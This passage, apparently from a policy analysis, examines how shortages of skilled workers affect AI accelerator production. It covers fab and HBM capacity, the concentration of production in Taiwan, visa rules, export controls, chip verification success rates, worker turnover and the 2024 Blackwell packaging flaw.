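The same machines then produce about 6% more good stacks. These success rates are hypothetical, but the mechanism is real, so a few excellent engineers could be very valuable even in a plant where every machine is busy. This is not evidence that a shortage of thousands of technicians is limiting the supply of accelerators. There is also no public evidence that SK hynix, Samsung or Micron lack the engineers they need on their HBM lines.

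Most of the capacity available in 2026 depended on decisions companies made years earlier. A new fab takes at least two years to build and equip, as CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* points out, and memory companies hesitate to build because they fear another collapse in prices. In July 2023, on the call where he announced the Arizona delay, Liu warned against extrapolating from a "short-term frenzy" about AI. That was sensible for a chipmaker in a slump, but similar caution across the industry has probably reduced the supply of accelerators more than the shortage of installers did.

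Labour has more chance of mattering between 2028 and 2030, because companies are building the plants for those years now. A plant can open only when its building, its machines and its staff are all ready, so the slowest of the three sets the date. Suppose that a company finishes the building 18 months after it starts, has the machines in place after 24 months and has enough trained staff after 27:

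$$\text{opening} = \max(18, 24, 27) = 27 \text{ months}$$

The lack of staff causes a three-month delay. If the machines arrive after 30 months instead, it causes no delay, because trained people would only have been waiting for them. In Arizona in 2023, the building was up and machines had been arriving since December 2022, so a shortage of installers could hold up the whole project. In late 2026 machines are hard to get, so some staff shortages will cause no delay, at least until equipment makers catch up.

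A three-month delay also has a limited effect. If the plant was due to open in January 2028, it loses about a quarter of its first year's production, and less in practice because new fabs start slowly. Output in 2026 and 2027 doesn't change. The loss in 2028 would reduce the number of accelerators only if the plant's product was the scarcest input at the time, and it may not be. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility that the present rush to build will end in overcapacity.

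American plants are the most exposed to a shortage of workers, since several companies will be equipping and staffing them in the same few years. Yu reports warnings that shortages in Arizona, Texas, Ohio, New York and California could stall production plans. But the American share of the expansion in AI chip production is modest. About 70% of the plants that TSMC listed in October will be in Taiwan, and some of the others will be outside the United States. A shortage of workers in Phoenix could therefore badly delay American production but have a fairly small effect on the world's supply of AI chips.

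The second Arizona fab will soon provide better evidence than any forecast. TSMC was installing its machines in October 2026 and wants volume production by the third quarter of 2027, about a year later. The first fab took about two years to go from installation to volume production. Some of the installers who learned on the first fab may still be in Phoenix. If TSMC keeps to its schedule with a more difficult process, the 2023 shortage will look like a problem of building in a new place for the first time. Customers are already waiting for the wafers, so weak demand wouldn't plausibly explain a delay. If the machines have arrived and production is still late, a lack of skilled workers will again be one of the likelier explanations.

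## Whether scarce know-how keeps production concentrated, and whether that is a danger

TSMC sent hundreds of specialists from Taiwan to equip its first Arizona fab. If most of the people who can get an advanced process working live in Taiwan or South Korea, other governments can pay for buildings and machines and still attract little production. Many American officials think this concentration makes the supply of AI chips less safe, but some AI governance researchers find it useful.

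### Who makes the scarce parts, and where

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's wafers at the 3 to 5 nm processes that leading accelerators used in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates. The chips produced that year drew on a world supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million such wafers. TSMC planned for its first Arizona fab to make 20,000 wafers a month, which gives a rough upper limit for the American part of its output:

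$$\frac{12 \times 20{,}000}{3{,}350{,}000} \approx 7\%$$

The rest of TSMC's share, about 83% of the world total, comes from Taiwan.

The 90% figure is the most relevant for accelerators, and other published figures are lower because they cover more kinds of chip. Taiwan had 68% of world capacity for advanced chips in 2023 if 16 nm chips count as advanced, while the United States had 12%, South Korea 11% and China 8%, according to I-Connect007's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence*. TSMC took 75% of foundry revenue from all chips, old and new, in the third quarter of 2026, against 6.4% for Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC (Counterpoint Research, *Q3 2026 Highlights*).

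HBM comes mainly from South Korea. In the second quarter of 2026 SK hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

The leading accelerators use an advanced packaging process called CoWoS, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes its capacity as essentially under TSMC's control. Other companies offer similar processes, which DIGITIMES forecast in 2025 would make up 28% of the combined capacity in 2026. DIGITIMES also thought a shortage fairly unlikely. But by August 2026 TSMC's packaging lines were full and some orders were reportedly going to Intel's plants in Malaysia, according to TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026).

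| Input | Companies | Main locations |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers at 3–5 nm, 2025 | TSMC about 90% | Taiwan, with up to 7% of world supply from Arizona |
| HBM, second quarter of 2026 | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea; Micron in Taiwan and Japan |
| CoWoS and similar packaging, forecast for 2026 | TSMC about 72% | Mostly Taiwan |

Forecasters expect Taiwan's share of advanced wafer capacity to fall slowly. TrendForce (2025) projected in March that Taiwan would have 58% of advanced capacity by 2030, down from 71% in 2021, and the United States 22%. By December its forecast was 55% for Taiwan and 28% for the United States, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, wants 40% before the administration leaves office, which Taiwan's government has called impossible (I-Connect007's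 *Taiwan Pushes Back on U.S., Citing 40% Goal ‘Impossible’*).

### How experience keeps production in place

Tacit knowledge is skill gained by practice that cannot be fully written down. An engineer who has seen a hundred batches fail may be able to tell from the pattern of dead chips on a wafer which machine is drifting out of calibration. She can write down the cases she remembers, but a newcomer with her notes would still be slower to recognise the next case. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of output can be faulty early in a chip's production, and that the share can fall below 10% with experience.

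This gives an established fab an advantage that grows as it produces more. Economists measure it with a learning rate, the percentage by which the cost of a chip falls each time total past output doubles. If experience $H$ lowers the cost $c$ according to

$$c = c_1 H^{\gamma}, \qquad \text{learning rate} = 1 - 2^{\gamma}$$

then a rate of 20% means that a chip costing $100 after the first 1,000 wafers costs $80 after 2,000, $64 after 4,000 and about $51 after 8,000. A rival that has made only 1,000 wafers by then has roughly twice the leader's costs. Customers prefer the leader, which gains still more experience from their orders.

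Experienced workers also tend to gather where several employers want them, so a company opening a fab elsewhere has to borrow them or send its recruits to learn from them. TSMC did both for its Arizona site. A company can evidently transfer its know-how overseas if it wants to. Decades earlier, according to IBM engineers cited by Irwin and Klenow, staff at IBM's plants in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Burlington, Vermont, regularly compared faults in a memory chip that both plants made, and yields rose at both.

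Concentration also depends on how much companies learn from each other, since a newcomer could catch up quickly if most knowledge leaked out. Irwin and Klenow studied this using quarterly shipments of seven generations of DRAM memory chips from 1974 to 1992. They found that the cost of making a chip fell by an average of 20% each time cumulative output doubled. A company learned three times as much from making one more chip as from a rival making one more, and it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. Experience with one generation of chips helped noticeably with the next in only two of the seven cases, so a leader could lose much of its advantage when the technology changed.

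Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, studied foundries instead. They used 17,089 survey responses from chip designers about the wafers they had bought between 2004 and 2019, which covered about a fifth of all wafers made for companies without their own fabs. The surveys recorded prices but not costs, so the economists used a model of competition to work out what the foundries' costs must have been. They measured a foundry's experience with a given process roughly as

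$$H = 1 + \text{own output} + 0.18 \times \text{own output of other processes} + 0.14 \times \text{others' output of the same process}$$

A foundry learned about seven times as much from one of its own wafers as from a wafer made abroad ($1/0.14 \approx 7$). The learning rate was about 22%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 28%.

Each wafer made by other foundries adds only a little to a newcomer's experience, but the total can be large. If foreign foundries have already made a million wafers on a process, a newcomer starts with as much experience as if it had made 140,000 itself. Goldberg and colleagues inferred this from the low prices latecomers charged when they entered. Chinese foundries, for example, first sold 90 nm wafers for much less than Taiwanese and Japanese foundries had charged at the start. The economists acknowledge that subsidies in the early years could have produced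 the same pattern, though they saw it among latecomers from several countries. When they left out learning from abroad, the estimated learning rate fell to about 12%, and when they also left out learning between a foundry's own processes, it fell to 4.5%.

Judging by the model, Taiwan's foundries also sold cheaply to gain experience. If they had ignored the value of learning, the typical Taiwanese wafer would have cost 9% more, the largest difference for any country in the study. TSMC's willingness to give up profit when a manufacturing process was new probably helped it stay ahead.

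Both studies make it plausible that experience concentrates production, but neither shows that workers hold the knowledge gained from it. Machines improve for every buyer over time as cumulative output grows, so better machines could explain some of the gains attributed to experience. Lessons may also pass between foundries through equipment suppliers such as ASML or through chip designers who use both foundries. Goldberg and colleagues list recruiting foreign engineers as one of several possible channels, but can't separate their effects. Their data also stop before the AI boom and exclude memory chips. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of DRAM, found weaker learning after accounting for companies making several products at once.

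Recent changes in the HBM market suggest that a company's lead can shrink quickly. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix's share fell from 64% to 50% and Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%. But the two South Korean companies' combined share rose from 79% to about 83%. Know-how may spread more easily between companies in the same country than across borders, although Irwin and Klenow found no such difference in older memory chips. Production may also have stayed in South Korea because both companies already had their plants there.

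### Money, suppliers and customers' trust

Capital cost explains why so few companies manufacture AI chips. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), TSMC has committed $265 billion to 12 American fabs and packaging plants, or about $22 billion each. Hardly any newcomer could raise that much before it had a customer. But cost doesn't explain why production is concentrated in Taiwan, since TSMC can spend the same money in Arizona.

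Nearby suppliers explain the location of production better than scarce know-how does. An advanced fab depends on them to deliver chemicals, clean parts and repair machines at short notice. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, dismissed efforts by Arizona and South Korea to build rival clusters and called Taiwan's supply chain unmatched (Chen, 2026, *TSMC chairman dismisses rival cluster pushes, says Taiwan's supply chain remains unmatched*), though he has an interest in reassuring Taiwanese voters that TSMC will stay. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expects most advanced chips to come from Taiwan for the foreseeable future, citing both its supplier cluster and its large pool of skilled workers. The two causes overlap because the suppliers' staff also have tacit knowledge.

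Chip designers stay with TSMC partly because they trust it. A designer may lose a whole product generation if its foundry's yields are poor, because it can't easily move a finished design to another foundry. TSMC also sells no chips of its own, while Samsung and Intel compete with some of the companies they want as customers. Samsung and Intel both brought 2 nm chips to market before TSMC in early 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), but these were their own phone and laptop processors. Samsung's foundry share has slipped since then, and Counterpoint Research thinks Samsung needs better yields to win advanced orders. A shortage of know-how could be the reason designers lack trust in Samsung.

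Government money explains less about Taiwan's current position in chipmaking than American officials suggest. The U.S. Department of Commerce blames foreign industrial policy for the fall in America's share of wafer production from 37% in 1990 to less than 10% in 2024. State support was vital when Taiwan's industry began, but Goldberg and colleagues estimated that from 2004 to 2019, apparent subsidies lowered production costs in every other country they studied by 4% to 7% relative to costs in Taiwan.

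More skilled workers outside Taiwan would do more to speed up the opening of TSMC's foreign fabs than to create a comparable competitor. If a thousand of TSMC's best engineers moved to Intel's unfinished fab in Ohio, for example, Intel could probably raise its yields faster, but it would still need customers to commit their designs to it.

### Shortages in Taiwan and South Korea

Employers in the existing centres also say they lack people. In 2021 the Taiwanese recruitment site 104 Job Bank counted about 27,700 chip vacancies a month and more than three openings for each applicant. That was during a worldwide chip boom, and many vacancies were for operators and technicians. The figures are too old to show how hard it is for TSMC to hire in 2026, and TSMC usually draws staff away from other employers.

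Taiwan's low birth rate will gradually make recruitment harder. Women there have had fewer than one child on average in recent years. According to the interior ministry, about 216,000 babies were born in 2004 and about 135,000 in 2024. Leaving migration aside, about 38% fewer people will therefore turn 22 in 2046 than in 2026. The decline can't explain vacancies in 2021, and fabs planned for 2028 will recruit people who are already adults.

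For now, TSMC seems able to expand quickly at home. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) reports that TSMC has nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity in each of the past three years and that CoWoS yields consistently exceed 98%. TSMC would have struggled to do both if it had been badly short of packaging engineers. A shortage of workers may slow it when it has to staff 13 new plants in Taiwan while lending experienced people to Arizona.

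South Korean memory companies compete with American recruiters for engineers. Korean newspapers have reported since 2024 that Micron was interviewing local engineers for its memory plants in Taiwan. This recruiting is some evidence that experienced memory engineers are scarce worldwide, since a company with enough of them at home wouldn't need to search its rivals' country. Each engineer who accepts moves experience from one centre to another without adding to the total.

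### American dependence on migrants

The United States needs help from foreigners to spread chip production to its own territory. Foreign students earn most of its engineering doctorates, and new fabs also need visiting specialists to install machines and train staff. The two groups are subject to different visa rules.

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new petitions for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire foreign graduates for skilled jobs. A worker can normally hold the visa for up to six years, so for someone who stays the full term the cost is

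$$\frac{100{,}000}{6} \approx 16{,}700 \text{ dollars a year}$$

That is about 13% of what the average engineer in the American chip industry earned in 2023. A large chipmaker could afford this for a rare specialist, but a start-up or a small supplier might not be able to.

The charge affects the main source of foreign engineers less than it first appeared to. In October 2025 the immigration service said it didn't apply to people already in the country who change from another status, such as a student visa. Intel could therefore hire an Indian graduate of an American university without paying the charge, but would have to pay it for an engineer recruited directly from Taiwan. TSMC can move its own experienced staff to Arizona on visas for transfers within a company, which the charge doesn't cover, so it avoids a cost that American companies face when they try to hire those engineers.

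Companies will find it hard to plan around these rules. The president's order set the charge to expire after a year unless he extended it, and it let the government exempt whole companies or industries in the national interest. Since February 2026 the annual H-1B lottery has also favoured better-paid jobs, which helps experienced engineers at the expense of new graduates. A company deciding now whether to train a foreign student for a fab that opens in 2028 can't be sure she will be able to stay.

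The biggest shock for visiting specialists was an immigration raid in September 2025 on a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. Officers detained about 475 people, including more than 300 South Koreans, many of whom had come to install equipment. Most of the Koreans flew home about a week later. The plant didn't make chips, but chip companies such as SK hynix, which plans to package HBM in Indiana, send the same kind of specialists on short visits.

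After the raid, American officials confirmed to the South Korean government that Koreans on short-term business visas or visa waivers may install, service and repair equipment bought from abroad. They still may not do ordinary construction work. This removes some legal doubt, but specialists who saw their colleagues in chains on television may still prefer not to go.

The people hardest to replace are those who have already started up a similar fab, and nearly all of them would come from abroad. Immigration rules could therefore slow the spread of production even if Americans fill every technician job.

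### Concentration as a source of danger

Lutnick argues for moving production because the world can't have all its chipmaking 80 miles from China. National security officials have told chip executives in secret briefings that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could cut off their supply, according to ABS News Service's *Taiwan Chip Risk* (2026). Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so a blockade could also stop its fabs by causing power shortages, without damaging them.

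The danger is greater because an accelerator needs every stage at once. Suppose that plants outside Taiwan could supply 10% of the world's accelerator wafers and half of its HBM, but only 2% of the advanced packaging. If Taiwan stopped, then

$$\text{output} = \min(10, 50, 2) = 2\% \text{ of normal}$$

A packaging plant in Arizona would raise that number, but another fab there wouldn't. TSMC's first packaging plant in the state therefore matters more for resilience than its place at the end of the building schedule suggests. The work going to Intel in Malaysia helps for the same reason.

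On the evidence so far, earthquakes are a much smaller danger than war. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck eastern Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC said more than 70% of its machines were working again within ten hours and all its fabs had fully recovered by the end of the third day. It estimated the loss at about NT$3 billion, roughly $90 million. An earthquake closer to its main sites could do far more harm, but a concentrated workforce makes supply safer in this one respect, because TSMC has experienced staff nearby to recalibrate the machines.

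Some people think the concentration also makes a war less likely. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes a "silicon shield," in which the United States has more reason to defend Taiwan because it depends on the island's chips, and joint work on AI may strengthen that commitment. If so, moving production to Arizona would reduce the damage from an attack but might also make one more likely. The argument is hard to test because China hasn't attacked Taiwan, and American support for the island is decades older than its advanced fabs. Even if it is right, the shield would weaken only slowly, since Taiwan is still forecast to have more than half of advanced capacity in 2030.

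If chip production in Taiwan stopped completely, existing AI systems would keep running for years on accelerators already in data centres, and the owners could decide which uses to keep. The halt would affect new models and growing services first. It would be worse for phones, cars and medical equipment whose makers have no substitute for Taiwanese chips, so AI isn't the only reason to spread production.

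How much the worker shortage adds to this danger depends on how much production would have left Taiwan without it. In July 2026 Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that American capacity was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026). Suppliers, costs and TSMC's own preferences would keep most production in Taiwan even without a shortage. The shortage probably prolongs the dependence on Taiwan by months or a few years at each new site, which matters if a crisis happens in that time.

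### Concentration as an aid to governance

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, treat the small number of producers as an opportunity. Governments can count and withhold chips, and the large data centres that use them are hard to hide, whereas data and algorithms are hard to control because anyone can copy them. Because so few companies make the essential parts, a regulator could in principle learn from them where most new accelerators go. It could then ask large buyers to report dangerous training projects, or refuse chips to those who broke an agreement. Refusal would be less effective if many foundries could make accelerators, because a buyer refused by one could try another.

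The United States has already used scarce skills this way. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security required "US persons" to obtain a licence before helping Chinese fabs make advanced chips. The term covers citizens and permanent residents anywhere, as well as anyone in the United States. The rule applied to fabs making processors at 16 or 14 nm and below, with separate thresholds for memory.

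Export controls usually restrict goods, but the US rule on chipmaking in China applied to people already working in Chinese fabs. A fab that owns an etching machine still needs someone to install, tune and repair it. Within days of the rule, American equipment companies were withdrawing staff from Chinese customers, and the Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The rule could hurt Chinese fabs only because China had too few people with the same experience. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, which suggests that losing foreign expertise is a serious obstacle.

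But the rule didn't stop China's progress. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7 nm processor that SMIC had made on older machines. SMIC reported record revenue again in the third quarter of 2026, with strong local demand, and the Chinese memory company CXMT raised its share of the DRAM market from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter. These results show that a government can't rely on other countries continuing to lack know-how, though they don't show that China can make accelerators as good as Nvidia's in large numbers. The rule also forced some people to choose between the two countries. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, gave up his American citizenship. A government can withdraw its engineers only once, and after that Chinese companies have a strong incentive to train replacements.

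Sastry and colleagues see other limits. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result, so controls on large data centres may miss dangerous models that someone later trains with fewer chips. Close monitoring could invade privacy, and a government or company that decides who gets computing power could abuse that position. These objections would remain even if the monitoring worked perfectly.

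The governance argument for concentration depends on few companies making the chips, wherever their factories are. TSMC's expansion in Arizona spreads production across more places but leaves one company in charge, so it could reduce the danger of a war or blockade stopping supply without making accelerators much harder to track. A successful Intel or Samsung would complicate monitoring only slightly, since both would be under the law of the United States or an ally. A Chinese foundry able to match TSMC would complicate it much more. People who value concentration for governance therefore have no strong reason to oppose training more technicians in Phoenix.

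### Whether slower chip production buys time

A related argument is that the shortage is good because, if chips arrive more slowly, AI companies will train powerful systems later and researchers will have longer to learn how to make them safe. Nick Bostrom argued more generally in *Superintelligence* (2014) that faster hardware progress was probably undesirable because it would leave less time to work out how to control advanced AI.

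The time gained from a labour shortage would probably be short. Suppose that the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year, and that a lack of workers keeps it 10% below the level it would otherwise have reached. The delay is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{1}{0.9}\right) \approx 0.15 \text{ years}$$

or about eight weeks. Because memory limited output in 2026 and nobody has shown that HBM plants lack staff, the actual delay so far may be close to nothing.

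Eight weeks could be useful if safety researchers used them well, but those researchers need accelerators too. When chips are scarce, the richest AI companies can outbid universities and small research groups, so a shortage may slow independent safety work more than the leading laboratories. Companies also respond by making their software more efficient, and they keep those improvements when supply recovers. If several delayed fabs then open together, computing power could jump suddenly, which would leave less time to adapt than steady growth.

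An agreed limit on the largest training runs would avoid most of these problems, because it could exempt safety research and be lifted when researchers were ready. An unfilled job at a fab delays chips for hospitals and safety laboratories as much as it delays chips for the most dangerous projects.

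## Whether staffing affects the flaws that reach finished chips

A shortage of workers would be more worrying if it let faulty chips through than if it only delayed working ones. An overstretched design team might check less before sending a layout to the foundry, or a factory that keeps losing experienced people might build sound designs badly. The evidence on design comes mainly from a long-running survey of people who work on chips. The closest evidence on factories comes from a plant in China that assembled consumer electronics.

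### How often the first version works

Chip companies often judge their verification by first-silicon success, meaning a design can go into production without a respin. In 2026, 5% of survey respondents working on custom chips reported it, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*. Siemens runs the survey with the Wilson Research Group and sells verification software, so it benefits if chip companies think verification is getting harder.

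Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* had 604 participants. Of these, 320 worked on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after manufacture. Many participants came from CPU, GPU and AI accelerator projects, which makes the survey more relevant to AI chips than most evidence about the chip workforce. However, the 5% is for the whole custom-chip group, which includes other kinds of chips.

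If all 320 people answered the question, 5% is 16 of them. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 8%. That range assumes a random sample, which this wasn't, and several people may have described the same project. Even so, 14.4% is far enough outside the range that chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

Comparisons with earlier years are weaker because Siemens changed how it recruited survey participants in 2024. From 2010 to 2020 the rate stayed between 30% and 33%, except for 26% in 2018, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*. Siemens recruited participants for those earlier surveys from industry lists, including the membership of its own Verification Academy. In 2024 it used a company that supplies survey participants, and screened them for relevant experience. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey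 Methodology Evolution* warns against treating results from before and after the change as equivalent, partly because the new method seems to have reached more people responsible for whole systems. Siemens' *2024 Wilson Research Group IC/ASIC functional verification trend report* calls the 2024 rate the lowest in two decades, but some of the drop may have come from surveying different people.

The mix of projects could also explain part of the fall since 2024, because more participants now work on processors and accelerators. Suppose that 3% of difficult chips and 20% of simpler ones succeed the first time. If difficult chips make up 40% of the sample in one survey and 80% in the next, the overall rate falls by half although no company has got any worse:

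$$0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 20 = 13.2\% \quad \text{to} \quad 0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 20 = 6.4\%$$

Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification, doesn't blame the fall on staffing. He lists possible single explanations, including a shortage of verification engineers, poor methods, tight schedules, bigger designs and too little automation, and then writes, "I don't think the data supports such a simple conclusion." He thinks chips have become complicated in a different way, because they now contain many processors, depend on embedded software, and have to meet more safety and security requirements. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* argues that a product can still fail when firmware, workloads and power management interact, even if every block of the chip is correct and its software starts up properly in emulation.

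Foster is right that the survey can't identify a cause, but his explanation doesn't rule out a shortage. Engineers have to check how the software, the power supply and the circuits behave together, and an engineer who understands all three is presumably harder to find than one who can verify a single block. Greater complexity could therefore lower first-silicon success partly by making experienced engineers scarce.

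The earlier surveys don't settle the question either. According to Verification Academy, companies invested heavily in tools and hiring in the years up to 2020, yet the first-silicon success rate didn't improve. The extra engineers may have made little difference, or designs may have been growing so fast that companies needed all those engineers to keep the rate from falling. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to compare equally difficult chips checked by different numbers of experienced people.

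### Why a respin can be good news

A company orders a respin because someone found a flaw. First-silicon success therefore measures cost and delay more directly than danger to the people who use the chips, and a company that tests carefully can score worse than a careless one.

Suppose two companies each make 100 serious mistakes in a design. The first finds 95 of them before manufacture, finds another four when it tests the silicon, and orders a respin to correct those four, so it ships one flaw. The second finds 97 before manufacture, finds no more in a hasty test of the silicon, and starts production, so it ships three. Only the second company would report first-silicon success in the survey.

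Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes an industry source who said that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, and who linked 70% of respins to changes in the specification. More verification engineers might catch some of the resulting errors earlier, but they couldn't stop managers or customers from changing the specification.

For a leading accelerator, the lost time usually matters more than the cost of new masks. Foster estimates that a set of 3 nm masks costs tens of millions of dollars, whereas Nvidia expected several billion dollars of revenue from Blackwell in its first quarter of shipments, according to Quartz. Such a company has a strong reason to do more checking before manufacture if that would save it a respin. But it also has a reason to send an imperfect design to the foundry early if engineers can find the remaining mistakes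 faster on real silicon than in simulation.

The survey's results for FPGAs come closer to measuring danger, because they cover bugs that escaped into production. Siemens EDA reports that these escapes have risen. This may be weak evidence about accelerators, because an FPGA's owner can often load a corrected design, so a team may accept a risk with an FPGA that it wouldn't take with a GPU. The survey's findings on schedules are more relevant to both kinds of chip. Most projects were behind schedule, and verification took up about half of project time, so a manager who needs to save a month will probably look to cut verification first. The published results don't establish whether managers actually drop important checks.

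### Experience at new chip designers

A year before the 2026 survey, Foster linked failed first attempts to the experience of staff rather than their number. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, he wrote that the fall in first-attempt success to 14% in 2024 was especially marked among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. He argued that these companies hire talented engineers but lack what chip companies have learned over decades, such as which unusual combinations of events tend to ruin a project and when a design is ready to manufacture.

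He also said that engineers used to releasing software quickly and correcting it later may see verification as overhead and allow too little time for it. Foster says verification should take 60% to 70% of the engineering effort in a chip project. If a cloud company plans for 40%, its verification team will be short of people even when every planned post is filled.

This matters for AI chips because cloud companies design many of the accelerators that compete with Nvidia's. However, it is an expert's judgement, and the article gives no success rates for different types of company to support it. The article also ends by recommending Siemens' verification tools and training. The description fits some cloud companies better than others. Google has designed several generations of accelerators and must have built up considerable experience, whereas a company working on its first chip has none of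 its own.

Newcomers can hire engineers with that experience from established chip companies, but this only moves the experience from one company to another unless those engineers train others. If a start-up recruits ten people who have verified several GPUs, its next chip may have fewer flaws, but the chip they were working on when they left may have more.

### Worker turnover and later failures

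The best evidence that staffing can affect the reliability of electronics comes from manufacturing. In *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover*, Moon, Loyalka and colleagues (2020) traced 45.7 million mobile devices to the assembly line and week in which they were made. They counted how many needed a repair or replacement by July 2019, at least four years after manufacture. The devices were smartphones made in China, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine.

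The phones came from 44 lines in a single factory between September 2014 and June 2015. The average line had about 300 workers, and 5.1% quit each week. Comparing lines with high and low turnover could be misleading, because a bad supervisor might both drive workers away and lower the quality of the phones. The researchers avoided this problem by using the factory's monthly payday.

Workers tended to wait for their pay before quitting. An average of 2.9% quit in the week before the payday week, and 9.3% in the week after it. Well-run and badly run lines had the same payday, so the jump in quitting had little to do with management. Phones made just after payday were 10.2% more likely to fail than phones made just before it.

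After allowing for the factory's improvement over time and for workloads, the researchers estimated that failures rose by 0.74% to 0.79% for each extra percentage point of weekly turnover. Their model uses logarithms, so at the 9.3% turnover typical after payday, the increase compared with no turnover at all is

$$e^{0.78 \times 0.093} - 1 \approx 7.5\%$$

These are relative increases. If 5% of phones would have failed anyway, a 7.5% increase means about 5.4% fail. The manufacturer kept its failure rate confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how many extra phones failed. In the published version, Moon, Loyalka and colleagues (2022) put the associated costs at hundreds of millions of dollars.

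The method works only if payday affects the phones solely through people quitting, and not, for example, because workers come in tired after spending their wages. To test this, the researchers left out the weeks after payday and compared lines with each other within the same week. Lines that lost more workers still made less reliable phones, but the effect was smaller, at 0.21% to 0.44% for each percentage point of turnover across the different versions of the test. Turnover therefore seems to make phones less reliable, though something else about payday may account for part of the larger, payday-based estimate.

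All of these phones had passed the factory's tests. Workers placed each phone in a fixture that signalled a pass or a fail, so inexperienced staff couldn't approve a phone that failed. The faults were probably too slight for the fixtures to detect. A weak solder joint, for example, might hold during the test and break after a year of drops and bending. This finding is the most relevant to chips because it means that strict automatic testing doesn't fully protect customers when a factory loses experienced workers.

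However, the factory wasn't short of workers. Recruits replaced those who left, keeping the workforce fairly steady, so the study measured the effects of lost experience and disruption, not of unfilled jobs. Output per worker is a better guide to thin staffing. When it rose by 50%, failures rose by only 0.4% to 0.9%. This comparison couldn't use the timing of paydays, as the main result did, so it is less reliable, but it gives little support to the idea that busy lines make much worse phones than quiet ones. Separately, ten more hours of overtime were associated with 1.3% to 1.6% more failures.

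### From phones to accelerators

The last step in the AI supply chain, where companies such as Foxconn build GPUs into trays and racks, is the most like a phone factory. People there still connect many boards, cables and cooling pipes. In *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024) described overheating and leaking coolant connectors as Nvidia's suppliers prepared to make the first Blackwell racks. They considered most of these problems minor and didn't blame them on the workforce, but careless assembly could plausibly cause such faults. A data centre can replace a failed tray, which limits the harm.

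The comparison with advanced packaging is less certain because machines do most of the precise work. But a packaged chip has thousands of tiny connections that heat up and cool down in use, and a poor connection could pass the final test and fail later, like the solder joints in the phones.

A fab differs more, because its staff affect the chips mainly by maintaining machines and adjusting the process. A badly adjusted machine could damage thousands of chips before anybody noticed, whereas a phone worker's mistake affects the phones she handles, so losing one good process engineer could matter far more than losing one assembler. However, a fab measures its wafers at many stages and tests every die. TSMC's new workforce in Arizona, with a lot of help from Taiwan, reached yields at least comparable to those in Taiwan. Good yields make a serious fall in the quality of the work less likely, though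 they don't rule out faults that appear only after years of use.

Turnover is also much lower in the chip industry. NVIDIA gives the semiconductor average as 17.7% a year, which is about 0.34% a week. If the effect found in the phone factory applied at that rate, turnover would increase failures by only

$$0.34 \times 0.78\% \approx 0.27\%$$

The estimated harm is hardly worth worrying about. The calculation probably underestimates it when the people leaving are specialists, and a company could lose many of them at once after layoffs or a rival's recruiting drive. But losing about one worker in six each year is still far lower turnover than at a factory where one in twenty quits each week.

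### The Blackwell flaw

Nvidia's experience suggests that too few staff is not the usual reason for flaws in AI chips. In the summer of 2024, a flaw delayed its Blackwell chip, though Nvidia seemed to be one of the companies least likely to be short of staff. It had 29,600 employees at the start of that year and had lost only 2.7% of its workforce in the previous financial year, about half the rate of the year before.

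Nvidia unveiled Blackwell in March 2024. In early August, The Information reported that one of Nvidia's manufacturing partners had found a design flaw unusually late in production, according to SiliconANGLE's *Design flaw discovery set to delay launch of Nvidia’s new Blackwell GPUs* (2024). Nvidia told customers including Microsoft, Google and Meta to expect a delay of at least three months.

Patel and colleagues traced the flaw to packaging. Blackwell was the first product made in large numbers with a new version of TSMC's packaging process, in which small silicon bridges carry signals between the two main dies. TSMC has to place the bridges very accurately. The dies, the bridges and the material around them also expand by different amounts when heated, which can bend the package. Patel and colleagues reported rumours that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges and the top layers of wiring on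 the dies. They added that TSMC lacked enough capacity for the new process, so the flaw wasn't the only limit on supply.

At the end of August, Nvidia confirmed that it had changed a mask to improve yield, as Fortune (2024) reported. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that the chip had needed no functional changes. In October he said the flaw was "100% Nvidia's fault" and that TSMC had helped the company recover, according to a Reuters story carried by TechCentral.

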